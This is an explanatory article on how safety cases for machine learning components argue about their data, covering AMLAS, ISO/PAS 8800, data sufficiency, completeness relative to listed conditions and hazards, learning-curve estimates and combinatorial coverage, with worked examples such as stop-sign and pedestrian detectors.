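# Data sufficiency, relative completeness and confidence arguments in machine learning safety cases

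## Safety cases for machine learning and the claim that data are complete

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one. Developers now also write safety cases for systems with a machine learning (ML) component, which learns its behaviour from data instead of being explicitly programmed. A typical example is the part of a self-driving car that detects road signs in camera images.

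Anyone who writes a safety case for such a component has to make a claim about the data behind it. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) laid out a process for building these safety cases in which developers claim something weaker than the natural claim that the data include every condition that matters to safety. The same is true of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, which covers cars and other road vehicles.

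### A small safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain published version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* in 2021.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply it to a detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. A missed sign could send the car into a junction at speed. To set a requirement, they start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, based for instance on a careful and competent human driver, and the number of signs a car encounters over that distance. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the detector has several chances to find it. They conclude that when a stop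 sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it, in the right place, in 95% of frames. Two more requirements limit false detections to below 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

The safety case for the detector then has these parts, somewhat abridged:

| GSN element | Shape | Content in the stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the top claim) | Rectangle | The detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment |
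| Context | Rounded box | Descriptions of the environment, the car's architecture and the detector, and the three requirements |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The safety process for the whole car has identified the right requirements for the detector |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about development and about deployment |
| Sub-goals (supporting claims) | Rectangles | The targets set for the model capture the requirements; the model meets those targets; the detector still satisfies its requirements once installed |
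| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Expert reviews and simulations of the requirements; test results for the finished model |

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context and assumptions. Drawing a claim above two sub-claims means asserting that if both are true, they are enough to establish it. A critic can therefore dispute the sub-claims, or accept them and deny that they are enough.

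Assumptions need close scrutiny, even though they sit at the edge of the diagram. SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. If the analysts who studied the whole car overlooked a way for the detector to cause a crash, every other statement in the table could be true and the car could still be dangerous. AMLAS leaves it to the safety case for the complete vehicle to justify the assumption that they overlooked nothing. SCSC also points out that writing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

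### Data as part of the specification

A programmer who writes a brake controller works from a specification that states what the brakes must do at each pedal position, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for the stop sign detector, because one high-definition video frame consists of about six million numbers (1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each with three colour values) and no engineer can define "stop sign" in terms of those numbers. Developers collect examples instead, which Paterson and colleagues describe as replacing a detailed software specification with representative data sets.

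A little notation makes the substitution clearer. In supervised learning, the kind of ML that AMLAS mainly addresses, developers assemble a training set

T = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

where each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is its label, such as "stop sign". They assume that some unknown function f gives the correct label for every input, so that y = f(x), and they train a model h to approximate f. The function f plays the role of the full specification, but it exists nowhere on paper. The developers have its value at n points, and only if the labels are right. Everywhere else they depend on the model to generalise.

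An omission is therefore harder to notice in a data set than in a written specification. A programmer or reviewer has some chance of noticing a case missing from a written specification, but when a data set leaves out a case, training finishes as usual and the model gives an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in T. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose developers reported very high accuracy. Later analysis found that 93.6% of the training data came from male patients, though the model was intended for both sexes. The data came close to specifying a model for men, though no one had decided to do this. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the developers should have written down a requirement for balance between the sexes.

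They also observe that developers like to leave requirements implicit in the data. This may do little harm in common situations. But safety incidents are rare, so a data set gathered from ordinary operation will contain few examples of the situations a safety case is about. Developers still need concrete requirements to build and test against for those situations.

### The operational design domain and the three data sets

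A data set only has to cover the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. If a manufacturer restricts a driving system to motorways in daylight, for example, the data need not include unlit country lanes. A narrow ODD makes claims about the data easier to support, but it also makes the system less useful and requires some means of keeping the vehicle within the ODD. Paterson and colleagues hold that engineers can derive appropriate behaviour for the system only if the ODD is described completely, and they say that how to assure this completeness is still being researched.

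Outside driving, AMLAS uses the broader phrase "operating environment". For an ML tool that screens X-rays for cancer, the environment includes the clinical pathway around the tool and how closely an independent clinician checks its output.

Within this boundary AMLAS separates three data sets by who uses them and when:

- **Development data** are what the developers build the model from. They include both the training data and what the ML literature calls validation data, which developers use to tune and choose between models.
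- **Internal test data** are for the same team's checks on each candidate model. The team does not use them to create that model.
- **Verification data** stay hidden from the developers until they judge a model fit for release.

The secrecy is meant to stop developers from adding an image their model got wrong to the training set and finding a new model that gets that image right. The new model may still fail on other images of the same kind. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the people who gather verification data should try to break the model by looking for hard but realistic cases inside the ODD. Their example is a car with its high beams on in fog and rain, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Data meant to represent normal driving are unlikely to include that scene.

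A claim of completeness therefore has different consequences for different data sets. If a condition is missing from the development data, the model may handle it badly, and if it is also missing from the verification data, testers will not find out whether it does. A condition missing from all three data sets can cause a failure that is discovered only on the road.

### Absolute completeness

The strongest claim that a developer could make about a data set is absolute completeness. Let C be the set of all conditions that can occur within the ODD and could affect whether the component's output is safe. A data set D is absolutely complete if

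for every condition c in C, there is at least one sample x in D that represents c.

The definition concerns conditions because requiring every possible image would be absurd. If each of the six million values in a frame can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits. A condition such as "light rain at noon" covers an enormous number of frames, and someone has to judge that a handful of them can represent the rest. One sample per condition is a very weak requirement, and a serious version of the claim would require more. The important feature of the definition is that C is a set of facts about the world rather than a list in a document.

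Even if absolute completeness held, it would not establish safety, because a model can fail even in conditions it was trained on. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its safety requirements. Absolute completeness would still rule out failures caused by conditions missing from the data.

Developers cannot in practice support the claim that their data are complete, partly because the number of combinations to cover grows so quickly. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, under seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden), which gives 16,856 combinations. Another feature with four values, such as the angle of glare, would raise the count to 67,424. Quantities such as brightness vary continuously, so engineers must divide them into levels and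 justify the levels they chose. Hawkins and colleagues concede that "for most practical systems completeness is not possible". They expect developers to identify the areas with no data and explain why those areas are not a problem for the system's safety.

The concession appears in an illustrative example, not in the mandatory text of AMLAS, which uses the word "shall". The mandatory text has a more modest requirement, that the data sufficiently cover the dimensions of variation already listed in the ML safety requirements. These are the performance and robustness targets that the component must meet for the system to be safe.

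A larger budget would fill more of the 16,856 combinations, but it would help much less with the other obstacle, which is that nobody can list everything in C. Suppose that engineers have listed rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, and have collected images for every combination. Then a lorry carrying new stop signs on its flatbed pulls out ahead of the car. If no one thought of that, the data contain nothing like it, and checking the data against the list will not reveal the omission. A long search that finds nothing new does not prove absolute completeness, because a single overlooked condition would refute it. Paterson and colleagues say that a complete set of possible inputs for their detector "is not possible", because the detector has to work in an open world.

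Engineers who cannot show that their list of hazards is complete can use the notation to state that they are assuming it is. This does not remove the difficulty, but it lets a reviewer see the assumption and object to it. SCSC gives "All credible hazards have been identified" as an example of an assumption.

### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 cover

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme published AMLAS in February 2021. The process has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a GSN argument pattern, which is a diagram with blanks for a project's details. AMLAS covers only the ML component and takes the whole system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, as given.

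Paterson and colleagues report that users have since applied the approach in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects. They focus mainly on traditional ML components such as image classifiers, not large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the approach to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It covers safety-related systems that use AI, with an emphasis on ML, in series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

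ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on data, which covers the data set from safety analysis through requirements and design to maintenance. The specification does not prescribe in detail what makes a product or process safe enough. ISO explains that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast, so it relies mainly on an assurance argument that each project writes for itself.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes a framework for self-driving systems that builds on ISO/PAS 8800, which it describes as moving the focus of safety work from implementation to data and tools. It also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and similar targets for the AI component. According to the proposal, no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves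 but can hand control back to a human. The same worry applies to AMLAS, which also starts from targets set elsewhere, because data can be entirely adequate for a target that is too lax.

ISO lists the 2024 edition as due for revision. In October 2026 it registered projects for the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions, and *Part 2* will cover general requirements. Later parts are to give more detailed requirements for ML.

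### The weaker claims

Developers can make three weaker claims than absolute completeness. The first, data sufficiency, is that the data are good enough for the stated ML safety requirements. The second, relative completeness (a descriptive label, not a term from either framework), is that the data cover every item on a written list of attributes, conditions or hazards. The third is that the developers know the remaining gaps and have good reason to tolerate them. They defend this third claim in a separate confidence argument.

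Developers can gather evidence for all three weaker claims without first listing everything in C. But these claims are about how the data compare with requirements, lists and judgements that people wrote down, while the top claim of the safety case is about a car approaching a junction. This leaves open what a weaker claim, if true, implies about safety.

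## Data sufficient for stated requirements

Data sufficiency is relative to the stated ML safety requirements. The same ten thousand street photographs could be sufficient for a detector that has to find pedestrians in daylight but not for one that has to find them at night. A reviewer judging a claim of sufficiency therefore has to know where the requirements came from as well as what is in the data.

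### From a system requirement to a data set

In AMLAS a chain of documents connects the safety of the whole system to the check on the data. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with several small examples about detecting pedestrians, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The system safety requirement: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions. Nothing in this sentence assumes machine learning.
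2. The ML safety requirements: the model must place features within 5 pixels of their true position and identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do this across the lighting conditions it will meet in operation and whatever the person's pose.
3. The data requirements: developers must gather images at all times of day, and in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on rural roads and under urban street lighting.
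4. The data sets: the teams collect, label and, where they have to, simulate the development, internal test and verification data.
5. Validation: someone checks each data set against the data requirements and records the results.

A mistake early in the chain carries through to the end. If the engineers forget about darkness at step 2, they can do the remaining steps perfectly and still produce a data set with no night-time images.

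York appears not to have revised this scheme. As of August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's official web page for the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offered the methodology and version 1 of a software tool from May 2022, and listed no second version. Paterson and colleagues restated the data stage in 2025 with small changes. The extension to reinforcement learning, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, keeps the same kinds of data requirement but replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, because the learner generates its own data as it learns.

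### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

AMLAS obliges developers to consider four properties when they write data requirements.

| Property | What the requirement specifies | Example from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended operating environment | X-ray images for a diagnostic tool must represent those from the types of machine in use in UK hospitals |
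| Completeness | How fully the data must span a set of measurable dimensions of that environment | Data for predicting life expectancy in liver failure must include patients with bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49 |
| Accuracy | How correct the measurements and labels must be | Labellers must record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway |
| Balance | How the samples must be distributed among classes and features | A kidney model for both sexes needs a requirement for balance between male and female patients |

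An accuracy requirement can contain a safety decision. In an example from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, at least three experts must check each image of a skin lesion and label it cancerous if they are in doubt. Some labels will be wrong, but most of the errors will be false alarms.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) proposed the four properties before AMLAS, in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, as what an assessor should look for in a data set. They treated relevance as a matter of validation, meaning whether the data suit their real-world purpose. For example, perfectly labelled German road signs are the wrong data for a car on British roads. They treated the other three properties as matters of verification. In their account, an assessor can judge balance by counting what is in the data set, but has to compare the data set with the outside world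 to judge completeness.

AMLAS defines completeness more narrowly than the 2019 survey did. The survey's definition included whether the data contained suitable combinations of features, so a set of animal photographs would have been incomplete if the background revealed the species. The survey also listed measuring completeness over the operational domain as an open problem. AMLAS requires completeness only over measurable dimensions, such as those engineers have already named in the ML safety requirements. This makes the requirement much easier to check, but photographs in which every cow stands on grass can pass if nobody listed the background as a dimension.

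### The argument claim by claim

The AMLAS pattern for the data argument has one top goal (G), a strategy (S) and two sub-goals:

- G3.1: the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
- S3.1: argue this by way of the data requirements.
- G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to create a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. The evidence is a *data requirements justification report*.
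- G3.3: the data satisfy the data requirements. The evidence is the *validation results*, with a separate sub-claim for each of the four properties. A *data generation log*, which records the decisions made while collecting, processing and augmenting the data, supplies the context.

(The 2025 diagram labels the last two claims G2.2 and G2.3, apparently by mistake, because those labels already belong to claims about the ML safety requirements.)

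The whole argument attaches to the main safety argument at an assurance claim point, which marks where a separate argument justifies confidence. Verification provides the direct evidence that the model meets its requirements.

The logic is easier to see in symbols. Let R be the ML safety requirements, Q the data requirements and D the data that the teams actually gathered. Then

G3.3: D satisfies Q.

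G3.2: for every data set that satisfies Q, developers can use it to build a model that satisfies R.

Together these imply that developers can use D to build a model that satisfies R. The words "for every" are an interpretation, but something like them is necessary for the inference because, as Hawkins and colleagues observe, many different data sets could meet the same data requirements. A requirement for images "at all times of day" would allow a set with ten thousand images from noon and one from midnight. A reviewer can use the generation log to see which of the permitted data sets the team chose to build and why.

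In practice, G3.3 is often weaker than it looks. AMLAS requires developers to justify discrepancies between the data and the data requirements, so they can keep a gap if they explain it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, which is a safety concern but impracticable to film. They also discuss JAAD, a public data set of pedestrians with extensive labelling and many poses but a limited range of crossing types. A team using it may have to justify its relevance to the intended deployment.

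Explaining why data are missing does not show that their absence is harmless. The danger of filming the child explains the gap but gives no reason to think the detector will see the child. In such cases AMLAS calls for augmentation, for instance with simulated images, and developers then have to show that the differences between simulation and reality do not matter. If they only record the exception, the argument also no longer follows, because G3.2 is about data that meet all of Q. Data that meet Q with exceptions need a new argument that the remaining data are enough.

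### Enough to build a model and enough to test it

G3.1 covers development and verification data in one sentence, but "sufficient" means something different for each. Development data are sufficient if they make it possible to build a model that meets R, while verification data are sufficient if the results on them would show whether a model meets R.

If the data are enough to build a good model, the team has reason to start training and, if the first model fails, to try other training methods before paying for more data. The team does not yet have reason to trust any particular model, because the same data can yield a good model or a bad one. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues do not treat sufficient data as a guarantee that a model will meet the requirements. Read literally, G3.2 is very easy to satisfy, since a poor data set might yield a good model by luck, or because the developers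 started from a model that someone else had trained on better data. For G3.2 to be useful, "possible" has to mean something closer to "likely, with the methods this team intends to use".

If there are enough data to test a model, passing the test supports the conclusion that the model meets the requirement. Suppose a model must identify people with an accuracy of at least 93%, and it gets 95 of 100 test images right. A model with a true accuracy of 92%, which fails the requirement, would do at least that well 18% of the time. A hundred images might be enough to reveal a terrible model, but getting 95 of them right does not establish that a model meets the requirement. With 1,900 of 2,000 images right, the observed accuracy is the same, but the 92% model would do at least that well less than once in 100,000 tests. Both calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the conditions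 in which the detector will work.

Inadequate verification data are a more serious safety problem than inadequate development data. If the development data are inadequate but the verification data are good, the model fails its tests and the team has wasted some money. Inadequate verification data can let a bad model pass, and no later step in the data argument will detect it.

Paterson and colleagues partly separate the two meanings. Their 2025 verification pattern includes a separate claim, G5.9, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. They also state that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because these data should over-represent difficult cases. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson took a different view in earlier York guidance, *Sufficiency of training data*, where they wanted verification data to have all four properties.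 The 2025 data pattern still reflects that view, since it lists the verification data under G3.1 and then has sub-claims for completeness and balance, with no exemption. A team that filled in the diagram literally would have to demonstrate that its verification data are complete and balanced, which is unnecessary according to the accompanying text. Separate data requirements for development and verification would remove the conflict.

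### Data that meet inadequate requirements

The kidney model whose training data came 93.6% from men shows how G3.3 can hold while G3.2 fails. Suppose its developers had stated four data requirements: the records must come from hospitals like those that will use the model, they must span the expected range of ages and laboratory results, clinicians must confirm every diagnosis, and patients with and without kidney failure must appear in equal numbers. The data could meet all four, and a validator would then correctly conclude that G3.3 holds, but the data would still be a poor basis for a model of kidney failure in women.

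As a hypothetical example, suppose the ML safety requirement is to detect at least 90% of cases in patients of either sex, and the test set contains 1,000 cases in the same proportions as the training data, with 936 men and 64 women. If the model detects 95% of the cases in men and 50% of those in women, it finds 889 and 32 respectively, for an overall detection rate of 92.1%. A team that looked only at the overall rate would pass the model, even though it misses half the cases in women.

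Where the fault lies depends on how the engineers worded the ML safety requirement. The requirement includes "patients of either sex", which the data requirements failed to reflect, so G3.2 is false. If it had specified only 90% overall, the model would meet it and G3.2 could be true. The mistake would then be further up the argument, in the claim that the ML safety requirements express what the hospital needs, because they would set no standard for women.

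The team needs evidence for G3.2 before it has a model, when such evidence is hard to get. AMLAS suggests expert review and statistical analysis. The most basic review traces each ML safety requirement to the data requirements meant to support it. This would catch the omission if the requirement included the words "either sex", and an experienced nephrologist might catch it even if it didn't. Statistical analysis can show that women make up 6.4% of the records, but someone still has to decide whether that is too few. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* called such imbalances straightforward to detect. It listed their effect on a model's performance, and how to correct for them, as open problems, so a justification report based on expert review and statistical analysis rests largely on judgement.

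The team can get better evidence by training several small models early, on pilot data with different shares of women (say 5%, 20% and 50%), and comparing how well each detects kidney failure in women. This tests G3.2 fairly directly for one feature, but only one that someone has thought to vary.

### Estimating how much data is enough

Pilot models can also help developers estimate how much data they need. The usual tool is a *learning curve*, which plots a model's performance against the size of its training set. Developers train the same kind of model on progressively larger parts of the pilot data and score each version on a fixed test set. They then fit a formula to the scores and solve for the training set size at which the curve reaches the target performance.

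Simpler methods of estimating how much data is needed work poorly. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that power calculations, which statisticians use to choose the size of a trial, fail to predict the minimum sample size if they ignore the learning model. In *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Kruzel and Klein (2026) consider the old rule of thumb of ten samples for every feature or parameter in the model generally inadequate for deep learning.

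Kruzel and Klein tried learning curves on six data sets from motion sensors, with tasks such as recognising what a person is doing or where they are carrying their phone. They trained at ten sample sizes and found that accuracy followed

A(n) = a log n + b,

where n is the number of training samples and a and b are constants for the task. They then asked how few of the ten points would give nearly the same curve as the later fits. In the versions of the tasks with more than two classes, the answer varied enormously. For one data set the first two points gave a curve within 0.5% of the reference. For two others, curves fitted to the first two points were off by 30% and 43% on average. On the worse of these, adding a third point helped, but the curve still predicts an accuracy of about 139% at the largest sample size. A logarithm has no ceiling, so nothing in the formula prevents this.

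Even a closely fitted curve can give a very inaccurate estimate of the data needed. On another of the data sets, UCI HAR, the curve from the first three points is 5.2 log n + 25.7 and the curve from all ten is 4.4 log n + 34.4. They differ by less than 1% on average over the range tested, which Kruzel and Klein count as stable by their stricter standard. But for a safety requirement of 95% accuracy, the early curve gives about 610,000 samples and the later one about 960,000. These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded. Such gaps generally arise because the curve is almost flat near the target, so a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the amount of data. If A(n) is too high by e percentage points, the data needed is exp(e/a) times the estimate. With a = 4.4, an error of one point means about 26% more data.

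With images too, small errors in predicted accuracy can accompany large errors in the estimated data requirement. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where their model needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The predicted accuracies were wrong by only 1 to 6%, but the estimates of the data required were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000 images. When used to make a single estimate from a small initial set, most of the curves underestimated the data required. One overestimated it, giving a figure of about 4.5 million images when starting from a tenth of the data.

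They propose collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming above the real target by a margin learnt from an earlier task. In their simulations, this usually led to collecting between one and two times the minimum amount of data. This error is tolerable for a safety case, since the surplus costs money but does not weaken the argument.

Some learning curves are hard to extrapolate. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) compiles learning curves for many methods on 265 tabular data sets. About 14% of the curves significantly violated at least one of the usual assumptions, which are that more data never worsens performance and that the gains steadily diminish. For multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, the share was 27.9%. Standard formulas fitted the violating curves significantly less well than the others. The result may not apply to camera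 data, but it gives developers reason to distrust a smooth extrapolation from a few points.

Recent medical work treats the target itself as uncertain. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a tool for projects in which the model helps to choose which images doctors should label next. It fits the curve

A = A_max [1 − (1 − δ)^((B/b + α)^β)],

where B is the total number of labels, b is the number bought in each round, and δ, α and β control the shape. The important term for a safety case is A_max, the accuracy that the curve approaches but never exceeds. If the requirement is 95% and A_max is 93%, more labels of the same kind will not help, and the team needs different data, a different model or a different requirement. The tool therefore estimates whether the target is feasible as well as what it would cost, and how much both depend on the exact target. It still has to estimate A_max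 from pilot results, and *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the accuracy of extrapolating from pilot data as variable.

All of these methods estimate how much more of the same data a team needs. Lucas and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that new samples come from the same source in the same proportions and that the model stays the same. If the kidney team kept collecting at its original rate, it would need about 15,600 patients to obtain 1,000 women. The learning curve would not reveal the problem unless the team plotted a separate one for women, with enough women in the test set to make it reliable. If the test set were also 93.6% male, the overall curve could level off at 92%, above the 90% target, and the team would conclude that it had enough data.

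## Completeness relative to a list of conditions or hazards

A learning curve for a whole data set can level off even when the data contain hardly any women or night-time images. Developers can look for such gaps by listing the conditions that matter and counting the samples for each. If every count is high enough, the data are complete relative to the list. This check needs little more than a spreadsheet, but the result depends on how the developers drew up the list as well as on the data.

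### Attributes, bins and a minimum count

A claim of relative completeness has three parameters:

- an **attribute list** A₁, …, Aₘ of features that vary in operation, such as light and weather
- a **granularity**, meaning the values or bins into which the engineers divide each attribute
- a **minimum count** k

A cell is one combination of values, with one value from each attribute. Let F be the set of cells that the engineers believe can occur in the ODD, and let n(c) be the number of samples in the data set D that fall in cell c. Then D is complete relative to the list if

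n(c) ≥ k for every cell c in F.

Absolute completeness has the same form, but its conditions are facts about the world. F results from decisions about what to list, how finely to divide it and which cells to exclude as impossible.

Suppose a team has 10,000 street images with pedestrians in them and lists two attributes:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Dusk | 1,200 | 200 |
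| Night | 1,000 | 100 |

The same images can be complete or incomplete depending on k and how the team defines the conditions. The data are complete with k = 100 but not with k = 150, because only 100 images show rainy nights. If the team merged dusk and night into "dark", it would have 300 images of rain in the dark, and the data would pass with k = 150. If it instead split rain into light and heavy, and all 100 rainy-night images showed drizzle, the data would fail even with k = 1. They would also fail if the team added a third attribute, whether the pedestrian uses a wheelchair, and had no images of wheelchair users at night.

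Adding attributes, using finer bins or raising k can make a passing dataset fail but can't make a failing one pass, because every coarse cell contains at least one of the finer ones. A team can always get a pass by using coarser cells, since any k images are complete relative to a single cell that covers the whole ODD. A claim that the data are complete therefore means very little unless the developers state the attributes, the bins and k.

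The same thing happens with real data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counts cells for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The paper uses 1.97 million rows of simulation data and sets k = 1. Its five attributes are the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds until closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 bins). Together these make 55,296,000 cells.

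They then collapsed two attributes, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, into one bin each. That left 192,000 cells, and the data covered 6,455 of them, or 3.36%. The simulations kept the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, and the previous advice has nine values, so the same data could cover at most nine original cells for each collapsed cell it covered. That is at most 58,095 of the original cells, or about 0.1%.

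Next they struck out the cells in which no collision could develop. Some of these had the aircraft moving apart vertically. In others the aircraft were too far apart to meet in the time left. The system's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that matters is therefore

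h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet,

where 1,500 feet is the edge of the ODD. At ten seconds it is 633 feet. The two rules left 76,416 cells, and the data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. More than two thirds of the cells the data had covered were ones that did not matter.

Stefani and colleagues maintain that this reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. That holds only if the other aircraft flies level, as it did in their simulations. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, as the declared ODD allows, altitude differences of up to 1,167 feet matter at ten seconds. A team could fill all 76,416 cells with simulations like theirs and still have no encounter with a climbing aircraft. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method and accept that a filled cell shows only that someone tested the region, not that the system behaves correctly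 there.

### Covering a few attributes at a time

Long lists produce far too many cells to fill. Twenty attributes with four values each make about 1.1 trillion. Testers often settle for *t-way coverage*, in which every combination of values of any t attributes appears at least once. The other attributes can take any value, as *TestifAI* (2026) points out for the two-way case. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, measure it as

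CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t attribute values and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data. If t equals the number of attributes, full coverage is the same as relative completeness with k = 1. With t = 2, the twenty attributes give only 3,040 pairs of values. Each image contains 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

The saving comes at a price, which a very small example makes visible. These four images cover every pair of values of light, weather and mobility:

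| Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | On foot |
| Day | Rain | In a wheelchair |
| Night | Dry | In a wheelchair |
| Night | Rain | On foot |

There is no wheelchair user on a rainy night, and three more of the eight full combinations are missing as well.

The case for accepting such gaps comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. This is plausible for handwritten code, where a typical condition depends on only a few variables. A neural network has no such conditions and may respond to dozens of features at once, so it is unclear why the 90% figure should apply to it. Cody and colleagues add that testing each combination once may not be enough for an ML model, because its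 faults are not always reproducible.

The strength of a t-way claim also depends on how the testers divide the attributes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images, where testers distort both the image and the question. If they treat "image variant" and "text variant" as two attributes, two-way coverage requires every image variant with every text variant. If they list the family of distortion and its level as separate attributes, two-way coverage takes fewer tests, but they could truthfully report full two-way coverage in either case.

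Cody and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts performance. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Their attributes were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and a region assigned by a second neural network that groups similar images. Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% at 90 degrees. Over the same range, the share of pairs of attribute values in the upright images that were missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 0 to 28%. They take this as evidence against critics who had found no link between coverage and error. But early experiments without the region attribute showed no such link, since rotation hardly changes loops or ink.

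A safety case needs the opposite comparison, the share of pairs found in operation that are missing from the training data. This share was 7% both at 15 degrees, where the classifier was 95% accurate, and at 75 degrees, where it was 20% accurate, so it could not be used to distinguish an accurate classifier from an inaccurate one. Missing pairs were more useful for identifying hard images at a given angle. At 30 degrees, the classifier got 76% of images right when the training data contained all their pairs, and 51% when at least one pair was missing.

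### From conditions to hazards

A dataset can cover every listed condition and still be unsafe. For example, labellers may have drawn boxes around the wrong objects, or the recordings may predate a change in road markings. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore uses both a description of the conditions and a list of hazards in the data, which it calls dataset insufficiencies.

Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, set out the requirements of its data clause in a guide for Britain's national standards body. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, developers must analyse their data sets for insufficiencies, root causes, and the potential of each to violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must then address the insufficiencies that could do so and specify countermeasures to prevent them, mitigate them or both. If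 H is the set of such insufficiencies that the team has identified, completeness relative to hazards means that

for every h in H, there is at least one countermeasure against h.

Completeness relative to a list of hazards is a claim about what the engineers did in response to the data. Anyone with the labels can recount the cells in a grid, but deciding whether a countermeasure works takes judgement or further testing. A countermeasure need not involve new data. A team with too few very dark images could have the system reject such images and put the car into a safe state, as Hawkins describes for images below a certain light level. The hazard would then have a countermeasure, although the attribute grid would still have an empty cell.

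ISO/PAS 8800 places this work in a dataset lifecycle, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) restates in detail. Developers write requirements for the dataset, design it and build it, analysing safety at each of these steps. They then verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits the intended use, and maintain it after release as roads and traffic change.

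The specification also names nine safety properties from which developers derive dataset requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that information does not leak between training and test data. Completeness is broader than in AMLAS. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the data have to cover the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations, and every required field has to be filled in, including the metadata. Metadata matter for coverage because an image without a weather tag cannot be assigned to any cell of a grid that includes weather.

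Whether a data set is complete depends on how the input space is defined. In Hawkins's example, the definition has a semantic part, which is the ODD, and a syntactic part, which covers properties such as image size and resolution. The team refines both as it learns which features affect the model. If it discovers late that the detector performs poorly in low sun and adds sun angle to the definition, a data set that was complete may no longer be complete.

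Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate verification with one requirement that a dataset contain at least 10,000 fully annotated images and another that pedestrians be no more than 70% hidden. A dataset of 10,000 annotated images of unobstructed pedestrians at noon would meet both requirements, even though it would include no partly hidden pedestrians and no other times of day.

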